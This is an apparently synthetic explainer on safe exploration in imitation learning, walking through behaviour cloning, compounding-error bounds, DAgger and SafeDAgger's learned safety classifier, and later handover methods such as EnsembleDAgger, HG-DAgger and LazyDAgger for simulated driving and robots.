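# Safe exploration near learned behaviour, and safety policies that predict an agent's errors

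## Why is exploration dangerous for an agent that has learned by imitation?

Safe exploration is the problem of preventing serious harm while an agent learns by trial and error. An agent here is any program whose actions affect the situations it faces next, such as one that steers a car or flies a drone. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies such agents, the agent tries actions, receives a numerical score and learns to favour the actions that score well. Some of the actions it tries will be bad, and while a bad action in a game only loses a few points, one on the road may wreck the car.

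In some remedies, the agent first imitates a competent driver, and engineers then limit how far it may depart from what it learned. Imitation teaches the agent to behave well in familiar situations but gives it almost no information about unfamiliar ones, and exploration leads it into those.

For a car learning to drive, a state is the whole situation at one moment, including the car's position and speed, the bend ahead and the other vehicles. An action is what the car does next. In *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zhang and Cho, 2016), it consists of a steering value between −1 and 1 and a yes-or-no brake. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The reward is the score. In that paper it is 1 for a drive without a crash and 0 otherwise, so it gives no information until something has gone wrong. Exploration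 means taking actions other than the ones the current policy rates best, to learn what follows from them.

The reference policy is the trusted policy that the agent imitates, often a human driver. Researchers also call it the expert, demonstrator or mentor. The primary policy is the one being trained, and it normally chooses the agent's actions.

### Behaviour cloning and compounding error

The simplest form of imitation is behaviour cloning. The reference policy drives while a recorder stores the camera images and the policy's steering. Supervised learning then trains the primary policy to predict the steering from the images. Zhang and Cho minimise the average squared difference between the two policies' steering. The primary policy never steers the car during this training, so the training is harmless.

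Suppose the reference driver always kept to the middle of the lane, and the clone steers slightly too far left. The car is now a little off centre, and the camera image differs a little from anything in the recordings, so the next steering error is likely to be larger. After a few seconds the car may be at the edge of the road, where the recordings contain no example of what to do. Zhang and Cho describe this in terms of reachable states, the states a policy can arrive at through its own actions. A good driver's reachable set is small because it excludes states that lead to a crash. The training data lie inside that set, and the clone's behaviour outside it is unpredictable. Researchers call the mismatch between the training data and the states the clone encounters distribution shift, and they call the resulting growth of error compounding error.

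Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016), in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, trained a neural network at the chip maker NVIDIA to steer from camera images, using about 72 hours of human driving. They judged that human data alone was not enough, because the car would slowly drift off the road. They therefore added images that looked as if the car had shifted or turned out of its lane, labelled with the steering that would bring it back within two seconds. On a typical drive in New Jersey, the system steered about 98% of the time, not counting lane changes and turns from one road to another.

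Recording more ordinary driving does not fix this. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) trained a clone to steer a kart around a floating track in a racing game. It fell off about as often after many demonstration laps as after few, because the laps were nearly identical and none showed a recovery. In a second experiment, in Super Mario Bros., the reference policy always jumped over obstacles from a good distance, and the clone got stuck whenever it stood right against one.

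An exploring agent deliberately enters situations that its demonstrations don't cover. An exploratory swerve moves a car off course just as a steering mistake would, and the policy that must then bring the car back has no training data from that position. An exploratory action can therefore cause harm well after the step on which the agent takes it.

### The classical bounds

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the damage from cloning can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose a drive lasts T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. Let ε be the probability that the clone picks a different action from the reference policy, averaged over the states that the reference policy visits. Then the clone's expected total cost exceeds the reference policy's by at most T²ε. This is because the clone has T chances to make a first mistake,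 each with probability ε on average, and a mistake can raise the cost of up to T steps by as much as 1 each.

With T = 100 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 100² × 0.01 = 100 failed steps, which is every step of the drive, so it gives no useful guarantee for a clone that is right 99% of the time. A clone can do that badly if it always errs on the first step and that mistake ruins the drive. If it would match the reference driver on the other 99 steps, its average error rate is only 0.01, yet all 100 steps are lost. Mistakes spread evenly over the drive do less damage. If each step carries a 1% risk and the first mistake ruins that step and every later one, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, and the expected number of ruined steps is about 37, compared with one if the decisions were independent.

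Ross and colleagues proved a better bound for a learner whose error rate is ε on the states that it visits itself. The bound also depends on u, the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the reference policy takes over straight afterwards. The proof replaces the reference policy with the learner one step at a time. Each replacement adds at most u, and only when the two policies disagree, so the excess cost over the whole drive is at most uTε. For the same numbers as before, the bound is 1 if recovering from a mistake adds at most 1 to the total cost, and 5 if it adds up to 5. If one mistake can ruin the whole drive, u is 100 and the bound is again 100.

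The contrast between 100 and 1 somewhat overstates the advantage of interactive training, because the two error rates apply to different situations. A clone needs 99% accuracy only in situations the reference driver encounters. The second bound requires the same accuracy in every situation the learner's mistakes lead to, which is harder to achieve.

Later theory narrowed the gap between cloning and interactive methods. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) traced the quadratic growth partly to the way cloning scores its errors. With the logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy for giving low probability to the reference action, the shortfall grows only in proportion to T, provided that the reference policy is deterministic, the learner uses the same parameters at every time step, and the true reference policy is among the candidates the learner considers (an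 assumption called realizability). The paper also proved that no interactive method can do better in general with the same number of demonstrated drives.

Foster and colleagues counted whole drives. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, counted labelled states instead, and also found that interaction does better when recovering from a mistake loses little reward. In their analysis, interaction has the advantage as long as one interactive label costs well under R/μ times as much as an ordinary recorded one, where R is the largest possible total reward and μ is the reward lost in recovering from one bad action. With R = 100 and μ = 5, R/μ is 20.

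Steering is worse than either result suggests because it is continuous. A clone's steering angle almost never equals the reference angle exactly, so an error rate that counts mismatches is close to 1 and the classical bound gives no useful limit. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that for some systems, any smooth, deterministic clone has an error while acting that is exponentially larger, in the number of steps, than its error on the training data. This holds even where disturbances die away quickly by themselves. Policies that commit to several actions at once, policies with more complicated randomness, and demonstrations that cover a wide enough spread of states can avoid this. Where the system is unstable, though, no method that learns from recordings alone avoids the exponential growth in error.

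Current driving models still show the effect, though it does not account for every failure. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao et al., 2026) tested seven models on 269 turns in photorealistic simulators. Inside junctions, the plan of one model, garage, strayed from a one-metre corridor around the human path on 2–3% of frames when the model was placed in positions a human driver had reached, and on 12% when it continued from its own positions. Yet the models removed most of the offsets deliberately introduced on the approach, and most models steered back after drifting on straight road. The failures arose inside the junction, where the models under-corrected heading errors of a few degrees, for reasons that are still unknown.

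### DAgger

If the missing data are the states that the learner itself reaches, the obvious step is to collect them. That is the idea of DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, which Ross and colleagues introduced. It runs as follows:

1. The reference policy drives, and the algorithm trains a first primary policy on the recordings.
2. The primary policy drives. Optionally the reference policy still chooses some of the actions, with a probability β that shrinks from round to round.
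3. The reference policy labels every state visited on that drive with the action it would have taken there.
4. The algorithm adds these labels to all earlier data and retrains the primary policy on the whole set.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat, and the version that does best on held-out data is the result.

When the car drifts to the edge of the road in step 2, step 3 produces an example of how to steer back. In the kart game, where each round used one lap of about 1,000 states, the learner almost never fell off the track after five rounds and never did after fifteen.

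DAgger's guarantee, the uTε bound, holds only if some policy among the candidates matches the reference labels well on all the collected states together. The training method must also be "no-regret", meaning that its average loss approaches that of the best single policy in hindsight. The proof requires the number of rounds to grow roughly as uT with unlimited driving in each round, or on the order of u²T² with a fixed number of drives per round. For T = 100 and u = 1, the latter means 10,000 rounds before constants. The kart needed fifteen, so the theorem is a poor guide to how much data a real task takes.

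The choice of states matters more than the number of labels. *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026) compares cloning with DAgger, which labels states that the learner has visited, for a robot that pulls objects out of a pile. With 111,555 labels each, cloning succeeded in 78.8% of test scenes and DAgger in 90.7%. With 26,373 labels each, the gap was wider, at 66.7% for cloning and 87.8% for DAgger. Gao and colleagues found something similar when they taught a lane-keeping model to turn. In one simulator, the model passed 19% of turns as shipped, 51% after training on human drives and 76% after a DAgger stage. They also tried pushing the car off its line and labelling how to steer back, much as NVIDIA had done with shifted images. The model learned to undo the pushes, but it drove its own turns no better than a control trained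 for equally long.

DAgger has two drawbacks, and the first is that it needs many labels. It queries the reference policy for the right action in every state it collects, which comes to about 20,000 queries over twenty rounds on the kart track. A planning program can easily answer that many, but a person can't. A person's answers also get worse, since people steer badly when the car does not respond to their steering. *Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments* (2012) describes a pilot who had this problem while correcting a drone that the learner was flying through a forest. When the drone turned suddenly towards a tree, his reaction time delayed the correction. The researchers added a sliding line to the video image so that he could at least see what he was commanding.

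The second problem is safety, because DAgger learns about dangerous states by visiting them. *HG-DAgger* (2018) objects that DAgger's early rounds put a half-trained policy in control of the vehicle. A larger β leaves more of the driving to the human, but control then switches back and forth between human and learner, which feels to the human like a lag in the controls and degrades the labels. It is unclear whether any value of β gives both good learning and acceptable safety. Zhang and Cho's SafeDAgger addresses both problems with a second model that predicts when the primary policy is about to err.

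### Catastrophe

When the kart falls off the track, it reappears in the middle of it. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, point out that earlier formal work on imitation relied on such restarts. That work therefore does not cover an agent "with only one car to burn", which cannot start again in a new car after a crash.

From here on, a catastrophe means an error that cannot be repaired later. It appears in the bounds above as a large u. If a single action can wreck the car, the reference policy cannot recover afterwards, however well it drives, so u is of order T and interactive training loses its worst-case advantage. The bound of order Tε therefore holds only where no single mistake can cause a catastrophe, which excludes the settings where exploration is most worrying.

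### Two meanings of "safe"

Any rule that keeps an agent near known behaviour needs a measure of nearness. For steering, the squared difference between two angles will do; this is the deviation of the primary policy from the reference policy. For policies that give probabilities, the usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Suppose that at a yellow light a car can only brake or accelerate. The reference policy brakes with probability 0.9 and accelerates with probability 0.1, and the primary policy does each with probability 0.5. The KL divergence from primary to reference weights the logarithm of each probability ratio by how often the primary policy takes the action:

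0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51

Two identical policies give 0. The order matters, since the same calculation from reference to primary gives about 0.37.

The support of a policy is the set of actions to which it gives a probability above zero. Both policies above have the support {brake, accelerate}. If the reference policy instead always brakes, its support is {brake} alone. The second term then divides by zero, and the divergence from primary to reference is infinite, even if the primary policy accelerates only one time in a million. The divergence from reference to primary stays finite, and is ln 2 ≈ 0.69 when the primary policy chooses each action half the time.

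"Safe" can mean either staying close to a trusted policy or avoiding a set of failures, such as collisions or leaving the road. Neither implies the other, and *SAFE-GIL* (Ciftci, Chiu and colleagues, 2024) explicitly separates them.

A car can stay close to the reference policy and still fail. Gao and colleagues took ten turns that garage had failed and rotated each of its plans, by a median of 0.7 degrees, to cancel the car's heading error. Seven of the ten then finished without incident, so plans about a degree away from workable ones had been enough to fail the turn. A car can also be safe while far from the reference policy. If a box lies in the middle of a wide, empty road and the reference driver passes it on the left, a car that passes on the right deviates about as much as it can and hits nothing. Staying close also means copying the reference policy's faults, so if the reference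 driver speeds, the car will too.

The distinction changes what data one would collect. Ciftci and colleagues had a simulated robot drive among obstacles while a disturbance pushed the robot towards the obstacles, so that the reference policy had to demonstrate escapes. Disturbances aimed this way made the resulting clone safer, but random ones did not. As the researchers raised the limit on the push from 20% to 60% of the robot's maximum turning rate, the clone's collision rate fell from 19% to 7%, while the average cost of its collision-free drives rose by about 6%.

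## How does a safety policy learn to predict the primary policy's errors?

SafeDAgger's second model, the safety policy, predicts from each camera image whether the primary policy's steering is too far from what the reference policy would choose. If it predicts a large error, the reference policy takes over. Zhang and Cho published the method in 2016. In 2017 they renamed the safety policy a safety classifier in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Simulated Driving*. The method is the same, but the new name fits better because the model sorts situations into two classes and never steers.

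### From deviation to label

To learn what an error is, the safety policy needs labelled examples. Zhang and Cho derive the labels from the deviation, which they write as

ε(π, π\*, φ(s)) = ‖π(φ(s)) − π\*(φ(s))‖²

Here π is the primary policy, π\* is the reference policy, and φ(s) is what a policy observes of the state s, which for the primary policy is a single camera image. A state's label is 0 (unsafe) if the deviation exceeds a threshold τ and 1 (safe) otherwise.

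In the driving experiments, τ is 0.0025, the square of 0.05. Steering runs from −1 to 1, so the two policies can differ by up to 2.5% of the full range before a frame counts as unsafe. Suppose the reference policy steers at −0.30 and the primary policy at −0.24. The deviation is the square of 0.06, or 0.0036, which is above τ, so the label is 0. If the primary policy had steered at −0.27, the deviation would have been 0.0009 and the label 1. Only the size of the error matters, so steering at −0.36 gives the same deviation as −0.24.

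Zhang and Cho chose τ so that roughly 20% of the initial training examples would count as unsafe, and the actual share was 22.3%. The threshold therefore reflects how accurate the first clone was, and a worse clone would have led to a larger τ. It does not directly measure danger. An error of 0.05 gets the same label in the middle of a wide, straight road, where it does little harm, as it does next to a barrier, where it may matter a great deal.

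The deviation also does not include braking. If a car ahead slows down, the reference policy may brake while the primary policy does not. As long as both steer straight, the deviation is 0 and the label is "safe". The definition allows other measures of error. *End-to-end Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, 2019), the first author's doctoral thesis, suggests that the distances to surrounding objects could also be used, which would bring the label closer to the risk of a collision.

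### Training the safety policy

The safety policy learns to predict the labels by supervised learning. For each recorded frame, it outputs a probability p that the label is 1. Training minimises the binary cross-entropy loss, averaged over all frames. The loss on a frame is −ln p if the label is 1 and −ln(1 − p) if the label is 0, so it is largest when the policy is confident and wrong. In the bend above, where the label is 0, an output of p = 0.9 gives a loss of −ln 0.1 ≈ 2.30, while p = 0.2 gives −ln 0.8 ≈ 0.22.

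The loss gives equal weight to false alarms and missed errors, although a false alarm only uses a little of the reference policy's time, while a missed error can wreck the car. Overall accuracy also counts both mistakes equally. On the initial examples, a safety policy that always predicted "safe" would be right 77.7% of the time but would never prevent an accident. Zhang and Cho do not report how many of the primary policy's errors their safety policy missed.

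The safety policy is a small addition to the primary policy's neural network. That network passes a colour image of 160 by 72 pixels through five convolutional layers, which extract visual patterns, and then outputs steering and braking. During training it also learns to predict ten facts about the road, such as whether there is a lane to the left and how far away the next car is. Zhang and Cho found that a network trained on all these tasks easily outperformed one trained on driving commands alone. The safety policy takes the output of the fifth convolutional layer and adds two fully connected layers of its own, so it takes little computation to run. But because both policies use the same convolutional layers, neither has any information about a hazard that those layers fail to pick up.

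The safety policy's training data must include some examples that the primary policy was not trained on. A network usually fits the examples it trained on better than new ones. If the labels came only from those examples, the deviations would be misleadingly small, and the safety policy would learn that the primary policy is almost always right. Zhang and Cho therefore collect a second set of recordings of the reference policy driving, for the safety policy to train on. They add that one could also set aside part of the original data.

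Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2018), in *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, applied this precaution more strictly. They split about 150,000 sequences of real driving in Switzerland into three equal parts, trained a driving model on the first, trained a failure predictor on the second and tested both on the third. SafeDAgger separates the data only partially, because its safety policy trains on all of the primary policy's training data as well as on separate recordings. Those recordings also come from the reference policy's driving, so they contain few of the off-course positions where the primary policy is most likely to err.

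### Why the decision needs no query

The algorithm needs the label only during training. It computes the label by comparing the primary policy's output with the reference policy's action, which the recordings already contain. On the road, the safety policy receives only the features that the primary network has extracted from the current image. The primary policy drives if the safety policy outputs 1, and the reference policy drives if it outputs 0. Zhang and Cho call this rule the safe strategy and driving with the primary policy alone the naive strategy.

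In the simulator, the car received 30 commands per second. A safety check that compared the two actions directly would have needed an action from the reference policy for every command. Supplying these would take a human as much work as driving the car.

A model can recognise an error without knowing the right action. Zhang and Cho argue that the boundary between safe and unsafe states is simpler than the mapping from an image to a steering angle. Steering through a bend requires a number accurate to within a few hundredths, while deciding when to hand over control only requires recognising the kind of scene in which the primary policy tends to go wrong. They give the example of a safety policy that separates crowded roads from empty ones and leaves only the empty ones to the primary policy.

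Some evidence suggests that this is roughly what happened. Zhang and Cho sorted sample frames by the output of a trained safety policy and found two apparent criteria for "unsafe", the presence of other cars and the entrance to a sharp curve. The safety policy had learned something closer to rating a scene's difficulty than to checking a particular steering command, which is not among its inputs. In the bend above, its output could not show whether −0.24 was too sharp or too shallow, so it could not be used to correct the steering. The safety policy is also likely to miss errors the primary policy makes in scenes that look easy.

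Hecker and colleagues tested a similar predictor on recordings of human driving. They labelled a scene hazardous if the model's steering or speed would differ from the human's by more than a threshold at any point in the next two seconds. They gave the scenes with the highest predicted risk to the human driver, and compared this with a baseline that handed over at regular intervals for the same total time. When the human drove 10% of the time, their measure of safety was 52.5% better than the baseline with loose thresholds (10 degrees and 5 km/h), but only 6.9% better with tight ones (5 degrees and 2 km/h). They suspect that noise in the recorded human driving had too much influence under the tight thresholds. The same could happen to SafeDAgger if τ is small and the reference policy is a person.

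Hecker and colleagues concluded that predicting a failure is easier than predicting the right driving decision. Their result supports the idea behind SafeDAgger, but their model never controlled the car. It always started from a position that a human driver had reached, so its errors could not compound during the test.

### The whole loop

SafeDAgger uses the safety policy during training as well as afterwards. The algorithm runs as follows:

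1. The reference policy drives, and the algorithm stores one set of recordings for the primary policy and another for the safety policy.
2. The algorithm trains the primary policy to imitate the reference policy's actions on the first set.
3. It computes the deviation on both sets, assigns the labels and trains the safety policy.
4. The car drives under the safe strategy, with the primary policy in control except where the safety policy outputs 0.
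5. The algorithm keeps only the states in which the safety policy output 0, together with the reference policy's actions there, and adds them to the primary policy's training data.
6. It retrains the primary policy on the enlarged set, and then retrains the safety policy with new labels for the new primary policy.
7. Steps 4 to 6 repeat for a fixed number of rounds, and the result is the final pair of policies.

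Step 6 needs new labels because the deviation depends on both policies. After the first round, the primary policy may steer at −0.29 in the bend where it used to steer at −0.24. That frame's label then changes from 0 to 1, and the safety policy should stop handing over there.

SafeDAgger needs labels only for states where the safety policy predicts an error, while DAgger needs a label for every state. SafeDAgger's new training data therefore consist mostly of difficult cases. Zhang and Cho compare this to a curriculum that adapts to the learner, because the selected cases change as the primary policy improves.

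The labels may also be better if the reference policy is a person, because the person is driving the car when the algorithm records them. Zhang adds that the human often keeps control for longer than under DAgger's random mixture of the two policies. However, the rule decides afresh at every time step and sets no minimum length for a handover, so control can still switch back and forth, as in DAgger, when a state is close to the threshold. In *TubeDAgger*, Lemmel, Kranzl and colleagues (2025) criticise both this switching and the extra work of training a classifier, and propose a method that avoids tuning thresholds for each environment.

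In step 5, if the safety policy wrongly outputs 1, the primary policy stays in control and the algorithm discards the state without asking for a label, so it never learns that an error occurred there. More rounds of training can correct false alarms, because the algorithm records the reference policy's action for each one. The safety policy can get better at catching the errors it misses only by learning from similar states that it did flag.

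Occasional random queries would help find the errors that the safety policy misses. *ASkDAgger* (Luijkx, Ajanovic and colleagues, 2025) includes such queries in a related method for robots, in which the robot shows its planned action to a human teacher when it is uncertain. The method uses the teacher's answers to adjust the threshold for querying, for example to maintain a chosen sensitivity, which is the share of actual failures that trigger a query. SafeDAgger has no comparable way to set its threshold, τ.

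A safety policy can also be too cautious. Zhang warns that it may leave most of the driving to the human, which would defeat the purpose of training a driver. Zhang proposes lowering τ to fix this, but under the thesis's own definition, a lower τ makes more frames unsafe and leads to more handovers. A higher τ would reduce handovers but leave larger errors uncorrected. The same reversal appears in the thesis's formula for the number of queries, which increases with τ. Zhang and Cho kept τ fixed in their experiment, although their claim that SafeDAgger inherits much of DAgger's theoretical guarantee relies on raising τ gradually.

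### The driving experiment

Zhang and Cho tested SafeDAgger in TORCS, an open-source car racing simulator. They repainted its tracks to look like highways with up to three lanes, and used seven tracks for training and three for testing. They added 40 other cars to each training track. Each car had its own maximum speed, so cars often overtook one another.

The reference policy was a program that received the car's position, heading and speed and the distances to other cars directly from the simulator. It kept to its lane and accelerated up to the speed limit until it came close to a slower car. It then moved to the left lane if that was free, or else to the right lane, and slowed down if neither was free. The same program drove the other 40 cars.

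After the initial supervised training, the experiment ran for up to three rounds. SafeDAgger added 30,000 selected frames in each of the first two rounds and 10,000 in the third. DAgger collected up to 390,000 frames per round, or about 3.6 hours of driving at 30 frames per second. It queried the reference policy on every frame, then trained on a random sample as large as SafeDAgger's selection for that round.

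Zhang and Cho report that DAgger made up to 39 times as many queries as SafeDAgger. That ratio is from the last round, when DAgger made 390,000 queries and SafeDAgger made 10,000. In the first two rounds, the ratio was at most 13. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to DAgger, which threw away most of the labels it had asked for. If it had drawn its random sample before querying, it would have needed no more labels than SafeDAgger. It is more informative to compare how well the two primary policies drove after training on equal numbers of examples.

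Each policy drove up to three laps on each of the three test tracks, once without traffic and once with it. Zhang and Cho counted the laps completed before the car left the track and measured the damage per lap from bumping into other cars.

| Training and driving | Result on the test tracks |
|---|---|
| Supervised training, primary policy alone | Did not drive well, even with more training data |
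| Supervised training, with handover | All laps completed without damage; the reference policy drove 7.11% of the time without traffic and 10.81% with it |
| DAgger, primary policy alone | Improved more slowly than under SafeDAgger |
| SafeDAgger, primary policy alone | All laps completed without damage after the third round |

The second row shows how much a handover rule can help a mediocre driver. The initial clone drove perfectly when the reference policy took over for about 4.3 seconds per minute without traffic and 6.5 seconds with it. However, a good part of this improvement came from the reference policy's own driving. The experiment had no control in which the reference policy took over at random moments for the same share of the time, so it does not show how much the safety policy's timing contributed. Hecker and colleagues' comparison with regular handovers partly addresses this,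 but only for recorded drives.

The last two rows are better evidence for the training method, because the primary policies drove without help. The SafeDAgger policy's steering also approached the reference policy's more quickly than the DAgger policy's did. During training, the share of time that the reference policy had to drive fell much more with SafeDAgger than with DAgger. Zhang and Cho conjecture that SafeDAgger made faster progress because it concentrates on difficult cases, but they did not test this separately.

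A perfect score means nine laps in each condition. If we treat the laps as independent trials, nine successes are compatible with a failure rate as high as 28% per lap at the 95% confidence level. The score is also capped, so it cannot distinguish a policy that would fail on the fourth lap from one that would drive for days.

Other limits come from the reference policy, which was a perfectly consistent program with complete information, available at any moment. A human driver would need time to take over and would not always make the same choice in the same situation. Zhang's thesis notes that a human may pass a slower car on either side, so some labels would depend on which side the human chose.

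The primary policy sees a single image, which does not directly show how fast the car is going or how quickly the gap to the next car is closing. The reference policy's decisions may depend on both, so the primary policy cannot avoid some deviations, however long it trains. In those cases, the safety policy can at best recognise the type of scene and hand over to the reference policy.

Zhang and Cho partly addressed the human's reaction time with one more run, in which the safety policy predicted the deviation one second in advance, or about 22 metres ahead at 50 mph. They report a similar trend, without figures, and conclude that SafeDAgger is realistic to deploy. But the reference policy was still a program, so the run showed only that such a prediction is possible in the simulator. It did not test whether a second is long enough for an inattentive person to react. In their talk on the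 paper, they said the next steps were to evaluate the method in the real world and to use information over time.

### Later comparisons

Bicer, Alizadeh and colleagues (2020) used SafeDAgger as a baseline in *Sample Efficient Interactive End-to-End Deep Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, running it in a second driving simulator, AirSim. They argued that it makes queries on states that do little to improve the policy. Their version divides the unsafe states into six classes by speed and direction, such as fast right turns. In each round, it concentrates its queries on the two classes where the primary policy is weakest.

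Both methods received 3,200 labels over ten rounds. On three unseen tracks, the average distance from the reference actions was 0.55, 0.50 and 0.36 for SafeDAgger and 0.48, 0.33 and 0.33 for the selective version. So even among the states that a safety policy flags, some are more useful for training than others. The reference policy was again a program, and the figures measure how closely each method matched its actions, not how often the car crashed.

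Khanal, A V and Rana (2026), in *DISEIL*, compared SafeDAgger with newer methods on five simulated tasks, four of them for robots. The policy learned each task once from exact state information and once from images, which gave ten settings. Each method could request 20 demonstrations, and only the choice of demonstrations differed between methods. With SafeDAgger, the final success rate on new starting positions ranged from 69.6% to 99.6%. The paper's own method, which groups failures by type before it requests a demonstration, ranged from 88.6% to 100% and had the highest average in every setting, with one tie.

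In one task, a human served as the reference policy for an agent moving through a five-by-five grid with three obstacles. SafeDAgger raised the success rate from 48.9% to 85.3% with state information and from 47.0% to 88.8% with images. This shows that the method can work with a person, though only on a very simple problem. SafeDAgger did worst when a robot arm had to learn to wipe a surface from images, reaching 69.6%, while a method that hands over control when several networks disagree reached 84.4%. These figures describe the trained policy and don't measure how safe the training was.

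### The safety policy as a value function

Zhang and Cho also compare the safety policy to a value function in reinforcement learning. A value function V^π(s) gives the reward that a policy π can expect to collect from state s onwards. The safety policy likewise takes a state and a policy and estimates how well things will go. According to Zhang and Cho, the two are the same if the reward comes only at the end of a run and is 1 if the primary policy acted exactly like the reference policy and 0 otherwise.

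The safety policy's output only loosely matches a value function for the whole run, because its labels concern a single time step. Suppose the primary policy has a 99% chance of staying within the threshold at each step, independently of the others. The safety policy should then output 0.99. A value function for the whole run would measure the chance of staying within the threshold at every remaining step, which is also 0.99 when one step remains but only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, when 100 remain.

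The safety policy also predicts a different kind of success from a value function based on crashes. Such a function would be low wherever a crash is likely, even if the reference policy would have done the same thing, and high for an unusual manoeuvre that ends well. To learn it from experience, an agent needs examples of crashes or near misses. The safety policy learns from differences in steering, which are available in every recorded frame, so it can give warnings before anything has gone wrong, a considerable advantage where a single crash is unacceptable.

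Even if the safety policy resembles a value function, Zhang and Cho explain that it cannot drive the car by itself in the current design. It would have to choose the action that leads to the state with the highest predicted safety, so the agent would need to know which state follows from each action. They suggest, but did not build, a safety policy that takes a state and an action together and predicts safety at the next step. This would bring it closer to a Q-function, which gives the expected reward after a particular action in a particular state. Zhang adds in the thesis that steering is continuous, so the car would have to search a range of angles for the best one at every step, which could take a lot of computation.

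SafeDAgger is a form of imitation learning. The primary policy learns only from the reference policy's actions, and no step of the algorithm uses the reward for driving without a crash. The primary policy reaches new states through its own mistakes, without deliberately trying new actions. Even an action that is better than the reference policy's counts as a deviation. Zhang and Cho acknowledge that the reference policy limits how well the agent can learn to act, and they leave improving on that policy, for instance by reinforcement learning, to later work.

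## What other signals can tell an agent to hand over control?

SafeDAgger hands over control when the predicted deviation is large, but deviation measures danger only indirectly. Later methods therefore used signals more directly related to danger, such as the primary policy's uncertainty or its chance of failing at the task.

### Uncertainty in the primary policy

A neural network outputs a steering angle for any image, however little the image resembles its training data. Dropout takes little compute and shows how firmly the data determine that angle. It switches off a few of the network's units at random on each run, so repeated runs on the same image give slightly different angles. The angles vary more in unfamiliar situations.

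*DropoutDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2017) turned this spread into a decision rule. The algorithm samples several actions from the primary policy and lets that policy act if at least a fraction p of them lie within a distance τ of the reference policy's action. Otherwise, the reference policy acts. The main experiments used τ = 0.3 and p = 0.6. Suppose ten sampled actions have an average equal to the reference action, but only four lie within 0.3 of it. DropoutDAgger would then hand over to the reference policy, whereas a rule that checks only the average would let the primary policy act.

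In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, DropoutDAgger trained a good primary policy without lowering the reward that the primary and reference policies earned together during training. DAgger and an idealised SafeDAgger, which compares the two policies' actual actions instead of predicting the deviation, both lowered it. Menda and colleagues measure safety by this joint reward, although it mostly reflects how far the robot runs. DropoutDAgger's rule also needs the reference action at every step, so it doesn't reduce the number of queries to the reference policy.

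A year later, Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, replaced dropout with an ensemble, a group of networks that learn the same task separately. They call the variance of the networks' actions the doubt. The primary policy acts only if it passes two tests:

- the squared distance between the networks' average action and the reference action is at most τ
- the doubt is at most a second threshold, χ

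The doubt test assumes that the reference policy drives competently and so keeps away from danger. The recordings then contain few dangerous states, and the networks' outputs should differ in those states. The algorithm cannot measure the distance to danger, so it uses doubt as a proxy.

Menda and colleagues checked this on a simulated pendulum, which is simple enough to map every state where a rule lets the primary policy act. These states lay close to the training data under the doubt test but were scattered under the deviation test, because the two policies' actions sometimes coincided by chance, often in dangerous states. With χ = 0.001, the doubt test led to no failures in 30 repetitions of six training rounds. The deviation test led to failures at both thresholds tried, and the stricter threshold reduced them but slowed learning.

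The assumption that familiar states are safe fails at what Menda and colleagues call bottlenecks, where the reference policy must often pass close to danger to reach its goal. A narrow gap on a daily route is one example. It appears many times in the networks' training data, so their uncertainty is low where a small error matters most. They acknowledge that their method conflates familiarity with safety.

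### Takeover by the human

EnsembleDAgger also offers no method for choosing χ. *HG-DAgger* obtains a threshold from human judgement. A person watches the primary policy drive, takes over when the situation looks unsafe and keeps control until the car is safe again. The algorithm records training labels only during these takeovers. It also logs the ensemble's doubt when each takeover begins, and sets the threshold to the average of the last quarter of the log, because earlier entries come from less mature policies.

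To test the threshold, the researchers started the trained policy from positions close to parked cars on a simulated two-lane road. The policy had about 0.6 collisions per kilometre when it started from positions with doubt below the threshold, compared with 7.5 from positions above it. It left the road 0.6 times per kilometre from the low-doubt positions and 12.1 times from the high-doubt ones. The threshold therefore separates better starting positions from worse ones, but even the lower collision rate is far from safe. The threshold was not used to control the car, since the paper leaves automatic handover to later work.

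In a test on a real car with simulated obstacles, the HG-DAgger policy never collided or left the road. The DAgger policy collided once and left the road once, and the cloned policy collided once and left the road six times. The paper warns that this is too little data for firm conclusions.

HG-DAgger depends on a person who watches constantly and reacts quickly enough. That may be acceptable for one test car, but one person cannot watch a warehouse full of robots this way. Later work therefore mostly returned to methods in which the robot requests help.

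### Fewer, longer handovers

Each request interrupts the human. *LazyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) defines the human's total burden as L × C + D, where C is the number of switches of control, D is the number of actions the human takes, and L is the time one switch takes, measured in actions. Each takeover involves two switches, so if L is 5, ten takeovers of two actions each create a burden of 5 × 20 + 20 = 120, while two takeovers of ten actions each create a burden of 5 × 4 + 20 = 40.

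LazyDAgger starts a handover as SafeDAgger does, but it returns control only when the deviation falls below a second, lower threshold. Engineers call the gap between the two thresholds hysteresis, and thermostats use it to avoid switching the heating on and off every few seconds. The algorithm can measure the deviation exactly during a handover because it has both the human's action and the primary policy's.

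Suppose the thresholds are 0.0025 and 0.0005, and the deviation on five successive steps is 0.0030, 0.0020, 0.0026, 0.0020 and 0.0004. With accurate predictions, SafeDAgger would switch control four times. LazyDAgger would switch twice, at the first step and the last.

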